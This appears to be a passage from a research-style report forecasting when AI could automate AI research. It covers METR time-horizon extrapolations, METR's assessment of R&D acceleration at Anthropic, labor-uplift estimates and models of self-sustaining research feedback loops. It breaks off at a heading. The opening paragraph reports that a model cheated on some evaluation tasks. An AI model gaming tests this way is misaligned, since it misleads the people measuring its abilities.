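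The next models' horizons were even harder to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and METR estimated its horizon at about 11 hours counting the cheating as failure, 71 hours excluding the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours counting it as success. METR (2026) also ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic.

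METR responded in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

Some forecasters now estimate time horizons from ECI scores instead. The index still separates the top models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 150 for GPT-5. But ECI scores don't measure task length, so forecasters have to assume that the old relation between the two still holds beyond the range where anyone could check it.

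### From a time horizon to a date

In spring 2026 the best 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. Suppose that AI research speeds up sharply once an AI can complete, with 80% reliability, a task that takes a person a working year of 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to grow by a factor of 2,000 / 3.1 ≈ 645, which is $\log_2 645 \approx 9.3$ doublings. It would reach 2,000 hours in 40 months, in 2029, if it doubles every 4.3 months, or in 65 months, in 2031, if it doubles every seven.

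The table starts from May 2026 and shows what happens with other thresholds and with the fastest of METR's three rates.

| Task length at 80% success | Doublings needed | Doubling every 2.9 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | September 2027 | May 2028 | September 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | August 2028 | September 2029 | October 2031 |
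| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | December 2028 | March 2030 | September 2032 |

Raising the threshold from one year to three adds only 1.6 doublings, which take seven months at the middle rate and eleven at the slowest. The choice of doubling time matters more than the threshold. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting point, the largest that ErnestScribbler considered, shifts the date by only five to eight months.

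An estimate based on the ECI puts the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Reaching a working year from there would take 6.2 more doublings, which gives late 2028 at the middle rate and spring 2030 at the slowest. The slowest-rate date is more than a year earlier than the one in the table, but the new starting point is doubtful because it implies three doublings in about four months, much faster than any rate METR has measured. Either the models of summer 2026 were a large improvement, or the conversion from ECI scores overestimates the horizon.

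The trend may slow down or speed up. Reinforcement learning used little computing power at first, so companies could increase that amount very quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of total computing power, the amount it uses can grow only as fast as the total. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months until the end of 2027 and every seven months after that, it reaches a working year in September 2030. The doubling time could also shorten, for instance if AI starts to speed up AI research, and some forecasters build this into their models.

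The least certain part of the forecast is which task length to use as the threshold. Some programs take one person a year to write, but most year-long projects consist of smaller pieces that several people can do at once. Cotra asks whether an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could handle a project of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others doing it. With 80 hours as the threshold, the middle rate gives January 2028. Cotra doubts that dividing up the work this way would fully succeed, because people on a long project rely on a shared sense of its purpose that never gets into the written plans. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

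### Clean tasks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace many of the world's knowledge workers. The tasks behind the chart are much tidier than most jobs. Each comes with complete instructions, and a computer can usually score the result, whereas an employee must deal with colleagues, half-stated goals and years of old code. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours. It has also found that AI agents do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the work as a whole.

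The horizon also varies a great deal by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, but at very different levels. METR expects horizons to differ by several factors of ten across all economically valuable tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own work with the horizons that ECI scores imply for the same models. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap was even larger against the best model of September 2026, and implies that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is only about 12 minutes. Going from 12 minutes to a working year takes 13.3 doublings, which would be complete in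 2031 or 2034 at the same two doubling times.

That may be too pessimistic. Naam discusses the reply that some of the tasks employees give AI are impossible. If 15% are, the AI would have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, that alone makes the 80% horizon look 5.5 times too short. A forecaster who asks for a year-long horizon on clean tasks because real work is harder would also count that difficulty twice by asking for the same horizon on real tasks. On real tasks, a working month might be enough. Reaching that from 12 minutes takes 9.7 doublings, which end in 2030 or 2032.

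A constant gap between clean and real tasks would only delay the date. Naam argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. Evidence at lower reliability fits the trend better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. If their success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, the 50% horizon grew about 3.6-fold over that period, doubling about every four months. Progress on real work may therefore be following the trend for tasks where a 50% chance of success is useful, but lagging where people need to rely on the result.

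Judgment seems to lag too. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

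These extrapolations are most relevant to predicting an Automated Coder, which mainly needs the skills that METR's original tasks measure. A Superhuman AI Researcher also has to choose which experiments are worth running, and there is no comparable trend line for that skill. A more direct approach is to measure how much AI already speeds up research, as METR did in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

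## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably speeding up research in at least one leading company, though nobody outside it can be sure by how much. METR concluded in an assessment published on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was the main reason the pace was still high. Other measurements since early 2025 range from AI slowing programmers to AI making researchers twelve times as productive. They differ so widely mainly because they measure different things.

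### What METR found at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

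METR also saw scores for models that Anthropic had never released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could place these models on the same timeline as the public ones by using the day each became available to most employees. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team judged that, on well-specified tasks, the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models had roughly doubled since the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. As with METR's time horizons, we can infer little about open-ended work from this estimate.

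The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts only for error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. The assumption matters because the index has no natural unit. A model that solves a few more of the hardest tasks might gain two points or five, depending on how much harder the analyst assumes those tasks are.

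When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests two reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later climb look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.4 could be too low.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would account for a speedup of about 1.8-fold, and if the pace has risen 1.4-fold, about 1.3-fold. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

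For now, AI is mostly helping people do research. METR found that AI working alone could not yet make major advances in the core parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this material because it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

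The redactions weaken some conclusions more than others. AECI provides some public support for the doubled pace, although the range of 1.1 to 2.9 is also consistent with almost no acceleration. The 80% figure has very little public support because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it. Even the people who saw the redacted evidence were unsure, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

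Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment. METR depends on AI companies for access and acknowledged that criticizing redactions could reduce its future access. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. However, METR does not seem to have sought this result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

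### From doubled progress to a tenfold labor uplift

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. Cotra took no part in METR's assessment and did not see its unredacted version.

Cotra starts from the fact that researchers control only part of the progress. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. Let $g_c$ be the old growth rate of training computation and $g_s$ the old growth rate from better algorithms. If overall progress speeds up by a factor $a$ while training computation grows as before, algorithmic progress must speed up by

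$$\frac{a(g_c + g_s) - g_c}{g_s} = a + (a-1)\frac{g_c}{g_s}.$$

With $a = 2$, this comes to 3 if the two sources previously contributed equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as computation. Cotra also gives 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster researchers alone don't produce proportionally faster progress. To relate algorithmic progress to labor, Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard tool in economics that multiplies powers of the inputs. If labor $L$ and computing power for experiments $C$ matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to $L^{1/2}C^{1/2}$. With $C$ unchanged, progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast requires $2^2$ to $3^2$, or 4 to 9, times as much labor.

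Finally, ideas get harder to find. Suppose research effort has to double for each year's worth of progress at the old rate to keep the pace steady. A company moving twice as fast has to double its effort every six months, but its staff and computing power still grow as they did before. AI has to make up the difference, so the labor uplift must keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift needed after several months is about tenfold, though it could be much more or less.

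A tenfold uplift in this sense is worth more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people doing one person's job would get in each other's way. Cotra compares the uplift to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world, so that they also think, read and hold meetings ten times faster.

The result depends heavily on METR's estimate of the overall pace. The table repeats the first two steps for other values of that pace, assuming algorithms contribute one to two times as much as computation. It leaves out the extra uplift needed as ideas get harder to find.

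| AI-driven speed-up of overall progress | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Labor uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.8 | 2.2 to 2.6 | 4.8 to 6.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

The row for 1.8 matches METR's central estimates, which are that the pace has doubled and that AI caused 80% of the increase. The rows for 1.3 and 1.4 are also compatible with the public evidence, and would mean that AI had only doubled or tripled what researchers get done.

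Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a similar figure. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, staff voted with emoji reactions and said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, and earlier research on programmers shows why.

### What programmers think and what the clock shows

METR ran an experiment with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. It randomly assigned each of their tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer on tasks when they could use it (95% interval 2% to 39%).

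A second experiment began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, making them about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

METR considers the newer result unreliable and probably too low, because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI tended to be missing from the experiment. More developers refused to take part, because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty by hand. The pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove more people away. Tasks had also become difficult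 to time, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

The experiments therefore probably understate how much AI can help programmers, while self-reports probably overstate it. Reported gains at Anthropic have been rising quickly. wunan noted on LessWrong that heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean above 3. The median was 4 times in a March 2026 survey and 12 in the October polls. The surveys asked different questions of different people, so these figures don't form a proper trend, but no respondent seems to think the help is shrinking.

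Surveys like these have other problems too. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, criticized an internal survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research wrote that Anthropic's published fourfold figure, taken literally, would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, without burning out. Redwood Research thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

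### From more code to more research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how eight times as much code would affect research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of $8^{1/2} \approx 2.8$.

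This figure would change very little if code and other work combined in a different way. If extra code is of little use without more thinking to go with it, researchers would spend less time coding and more time thinking. AI must then have made each hour of coding at least 23 times as productive to produce eight times the code, and the uplift would be about 2.75. If code can instead replace most other work, researchers would code nearly all day. Making each hour of coding about four times as productive would then be enough to explain the extra code, and the uplift would be about 3.1.

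The quality of the code matters more. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the range to 2.3–2.7. AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. If Anthropic's code has become 1.8 times as wordy, the uplift is only about 2. Kwa also worries about code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5 but noted that others at METR disagreed.

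The three months between Kwa's figure of 2.5 and Cotra's figure of 10 can't easily explain the difference. In Kwa's basic formula, a tenfold uplift from coding alone would require 100 times as much code. If Cotra is right, AI must also be helping a great deal with the rest of the job, including planning experiments and interpreting the results.

They also disagree about how much uplift a doubling needs. Kwa expected research to double in speed at an uplift of about 3.5, based on a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that progress rises with labor to the power of 0.55. That is close to Cotra's square-root rule. But Kwa's estimate is for the speed of research, whereas METR measured how fast models improve, which also depends on training computation. Cotra's figure is higher mostly because she corrects for training computation and for ideas getting harder to find.

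### From finished tasks to faster progress

AI companies have also begun to count the research tasks that AI does by itself. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. At Anthropic, Claude leads about 26% of research and development work, while people supervise and give high-level direction. That figure was still zero in February, according to Waldvogel (2026), *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work*.

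These shares are difficult to convert into a speed-up. If a researcher's whole job consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks, and handing them over took no time, an AI that finished 46% of them would let the researcher work $1/(1-0.46) \approx 1.9$ times as fast. The 23% finished in March would give 1.3. In practice, researchers have to check the results, and much of their work consists of longer tasks, which lowers the speed-up. But AI also helps with tasks it cannot finish alone and lets researchers try ideas they would otherwise have dropped.

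Finishing more tasks also doesn't guarantee faster progress, since experiments may still fail or have to wait for training runs. Of these measurements, only METR's assessment covers the overall pace of progress, but it separates AI's effect from other causes much less reliably than a randomized experiment can.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

Larger training runs could have produced better models without any help from AI. METR, which saw the figures, is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This doesn't rule out faster growth in Anthropic's staff or its computing power for experiments, either of which would mean that researchers needed less help from AI to reach the same pace.

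One unusually good model could also look like a trend. Anthropic's Mythos models scored far above the earlier line, and Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no change in pace afterwards. The unreleased models fit that pattern less well, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data quite well. So a jump may explain part of the rise but probably not all of it.

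The possibility that Anthropic was just catching up with OpenAI is harder to rule out. In a November 2026 post to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic may just have made the same advance in reinforcement learning later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough to cause it.

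METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. The dispute is about why the pace has stayed high. Cotra argues that ideas get harder to find, which suggests that gains from a new training method should fade unless something else takes over. But OpenAI's models kept improving along a roughly straight line after 2024, so a new method can apparently support a faster pace for quite a while. A second speed-up at OpenAI, whose researchers also have capable agents, would be good evidence that AI is the cause. METR may have a strong answer to the catching-up argument, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

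If Anthropic began training its models more closely on the kinds of task in its benchmarks, AECI would rise faster than the models' real usefulness. METR suggests that Anthropic tunes its models less than other companies do, which would be evidence against this, but that is only one of METR's two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. METR is also unsure how closely the scores track ability in real work. The growing share of research tasks that agents finish at both companies is some evidence that the improvement is more than tuning, but it doesn't show that the improvement has doubled in speed.

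### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of its models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the July 2026 version sets two conditions for this threshold: the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

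During 2026, Anthropic has publicly described itself as increasingly close to the threshold. In April it said its acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident of this because its tests were becoming too easy. The private version of the August report put the acceleration closer to the threshold, with a central estimate just below two. METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its autumn filing for a public share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

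Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed their early warning threshold by 15 July, though it agrees that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

The answer depends partly on the comparison period. METR compared the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow stretch for Anthropic. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate, so if an earlier period was faster, the ratio of the current pace to the baseline would be smaller. The answer also depends on the wording about causes. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, its own contribution is a factor of 1.8, which falls short of a doubling caused by AI alone but could satisfy the July wording.

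Before these findings, few outside researchers had expected such a large speed-up so early. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would keep the pace from rising further over the next year, and several forecasters moved their dates earlier in response.

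## When would faster AI research start to feed on itself?

Once AI has doubled the pace of AI research, that pace could hold, fall back or keep rising. It will keep rising if each improvement in AI software adds enough research labor to bring the next improvement sooner. A short equation from economics gives the exact condition, but it leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and much of the debate is about how much that matters.

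### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a company can get from a fixed stock of computers, and let $L$ be the research labor that goes into improving it. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a general law for how new ideas accumulate, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to software:

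$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

The constant $c$ only sets the overall pace. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra labor helps. At $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At $\lambda = 0.5$, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The true value is probably below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At $\beta = 0$, they don't get harder to find, and a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. At $\beta = 0.5$, that percentage halves each time the software becomes four times as efficient.

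Now suppose AI does all the research. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so labor grows in proportion to efficiency, say $L = kA$. Putting this into the equation and dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Growth is then hyperbolic, as in von Foerster's population curve, with $b = \lambda - \beta$, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite at a definite date. If $\lambda$ is smaller than $\beta$, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Forecasters usually write the condition for a self-sustaining loop as $r = \lambda/\beta > 1$. Cotra calls the two outcomes "foom" and "fizzle".

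When $r$ is close to 1, progress that will keep accelerating and progress that will fizzle out look similar for a long time. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$. If $\beta = 0.4$, then $r = 1.25$, and progress is only twice as fast as at the start once software has become a thousand times as efficient. If $\beta = 0.6$, then $r = 0.83$, and progress is half as fast after the same improvement.

An acceleration can also begin when $r$ is below 1. When AI takes over research from people, the amount of research labor jumps and progress speeds up whatever the exponents are. The value of $r$ then determines whether the speed-up grows or fades.

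### Published estimates of the ratio

If research labor grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows $r$ times as fast. The ratio of the two growth rates therefore gives an estimate of $r$, but good records of either rate are scarce.

Epoch AI found its best data in Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change, so the number of tests measures their effort. They also estimate how much each update improves the program's play, and Epoch AI converted those estimates into equivalent gains in computing time. The result was $r = 0.83$ with a standard error of 0.15, or a range of about 0.5 to 1.1.

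Epoch AI also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and programs that solve logic puzzles. For each, it had only an average rate of software progress and measured effort by the number of authors publishing in the field. The central estimates were all above 1, but none clearly so. Two of the estimates also measure something other than $A$. The vision data, for example, show how much less computation it takes to train a system, not how many AI researchers a computer can run. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), the paper behind these figures, describes the statistical methods.

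For the US economy as a whole, estimates of $r$ are only about 0.25 to 0.32. Software therefore looks unusually favorable to a feedback loop, although Epoch AI doesn't consider the evidence strong. It also points out that the condition for a loop is much easier to meet if hardware grows along with software.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* adds a ceiling to the same kind of model. As software approaches the greatest efficiency physically possible, $r$ falls and progress slows, so how far the loop goes depends on how much more efficient software can still become. Forethought bases $r$ mainly on how quickly the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen. According to the AI Futures Project, it then raises the estimate because better software also produces more capable AI. That adjustment could matter a lot, since one excellent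 researcher may be worth more than several average ones, but it is much harder to measure than the fall in computation.

### Experiments need computing power

The condition $r > 1$ assumes that thinking alone improves software. But researchers also have to test their ideas, which requires chips. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might be stuck waiting for results.

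Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine computing power for research, $K$, with labor, $L$, into total research effort $F$:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

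Here $\gamma$ is the weight on computing power. When $\sigma$ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. When $\sigma$ equals 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas rule that Cotra used to estimate labor uplift.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and $\sigma = 0.5$. Both exponents inside the brackets are then $-1$, as is the one outside, and the formula simplifies to

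$$F = \frac{2KL}{K+L}.$$

With $K$ fixed at 1, research effort is 1 when $L = 1$. Ten times the labor raises it to 20/11, or about 1.8. It never reaches 2, however much labor the company adds. The table compares this case with two others. Its last row gives the condition that Whitfill and Wu derive for a self-sustaining loop with fixed computing power, rewritten in terms of $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

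| Labor multiplied by | Effort if $\sigma = 0.5$ | Effort if $\sigma = 1$ | Effort if $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |
| **Condition for the loop** | $\beta < 0$ | $\lambda/\beta > 2$ | $\lambda/\beta > 1$ |

If $\sigma$ is below 1, the loop needs a negative $\beta$, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers. The question is hard to settle from experience because the three cases in the table differ by less than a tenth when labor only doubles.

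METR's findings at Anthropic provide a rough test. By Cotra's method, METR's central estimates imply that AI has made algorithmic progress 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast. But with $\sigma = 0.5$ and equal weights, more labor alone could at most double the speed. Either labor can replace computing power more easily than this case assumes, or computing power has a lower weight (a weight of one third would raise the limit to 3), or Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew unusually fast, or METR's estimate is too high. At the low end of METR's range, the limit would not yet have been noticeable.

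### Attempts to measure the bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from 27 yearly observations of what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so a company that can easily substitute one for the other should have bought much more computing power per employee. The companies had bought so much more that the estimate was 2.58, well into the range where a loop is possible.

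They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, not just more computation. Those models have grown so quickly that each such experiment has become more expensive, even though each calculation has become cheaper. Under this assumption, the companies were spending more because they had no substitute for large experiments, and the estimate drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

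The same purchases therefore support either conclusion, and the data are weak for both. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of the ratio between research and training spending, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing power for research as for training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The period is also a poor guide to the future because automated research would make labor grow much faster than computing power, the reverse of the pattern until 2024.

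*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* takes the middle case, with $\sigma = 1$ and a weight of two thirds on computing power. It estimates that computing power at a leading company grew at a rate of about 1.3, labor at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. Together, the two inputs grew at $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1.3 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.85 \approx 1.15$, which gives an $r$ of about 0.96. With computing power fixed, only labor's one-third weight counts, so the effective ratio is about 0.3 and the feedback loop dies out. The post proposes replacing these calculations with direct tests, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress.

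People who still expect a loop have several replies. More labor could go into designing better experiments, or into running small ones and predicting what would happen at full size. Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes that AI is no better at such predictions than people are. If AI became better, the same chips would support more useful experiments. The AI Futures Project adds that a company with abundant labor could move to kinds of research that need less computation. Computing power also isn't fixed, since companies keep building data centers. Mowshowitz notes that METR has so far seen no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic.

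Two papers from autumn 2026 separate the possible bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the computing power a company needs to run experiments, to run AI researchers, and to train new models. A company could run short of any of these, or of people for the parts of research that AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies the shortage of people and leaves experiments aside. In its model, better AI does more work per chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because research needs all the tasks, the feedback loop would stall at those left to people if AI only did more work per chip, so AI also has to keep learning new tasks.

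### How the AI Futures Model works

To turn a condition into a date, forecasters also need to know how capable AI is now and how quickly it is improving. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE start from estimates of the computation needed for human-level AI, much as Cotra's biological anchors did. Both models divide research into many tasks and assume AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI, but newer data on computing power and algorithms move that to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034.

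The AI Futures Project published its own model in December 2025. The model starts with projections of the leading company's computing power and staff. Research makes the company's software more efficient, and the model multiplies that efficiency by training computation to get effective compute, which determines how capable the company's AI is at each date.

The original version then used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) needs. A forecaster chose the task length an AC must handle, and the model extended the time horizon trend until AI reached that length. Before that point, AI does a growing share of the coding, so the company can set up experiments faster and raise effective compute sooner. But even instant coding would speed up research only to a limited extent, because the supply of chips also limits experiments.

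Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, eases that bottleneck. In August 2026 Lifland estimated that the experiments a top researcher chooses are about four times as valuable as those a median researcher chooses. An AI with top-level taste could therefore learn about four times as much from the same chips as one with median taste. The time from AC to Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) depends on how good AI's taste already is when coding becomes fully automatic, how quickly that taste improves, and how much the faster coding speeds up the rest of the work.

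After SAR, people no longer affect the pace, and the model's version of the condition $r > 1$ is that improvements in taste alone, with no extra chips or better coding, make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. The December 2025 median case did not meet this condition, since each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before, but 38% of simulated runs did. In the other runs, growing computing power can still carry progress forward, though more slowly. Lifland put the chance of getting from AC to superintelligence at 30% within a year and 60% within three years. Superintelligence here means AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

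### From *AI 2027* to the later dates of December 2025

In the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level around mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The forecasting models behind the scenario estimated when a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than AC, would arrive. Lifland's version gave a median of December 2028, but he distrusted it enough to put his own median in 2030.

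With Lifland's middle value for every input, the December 2025 model moved the forecast date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About a year of this roughly five-year delay came from new estimates of inputs such as the growth of time horizons, another year from slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and another from including experiments as a bottleneck.

The remaining two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI helps before coding is fully automatic. The old model in effect set $\beta$ to zero, so if AI doubled the speed of research, the software's growth rate stayed doubled forever, even though ideas should have become harder to find. It also assumed large gains from half-capable AI, partly because of a programming error. Both problems needed fixing, but the new model predicted much less early acceleration than METR later found at Anthropic.

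### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

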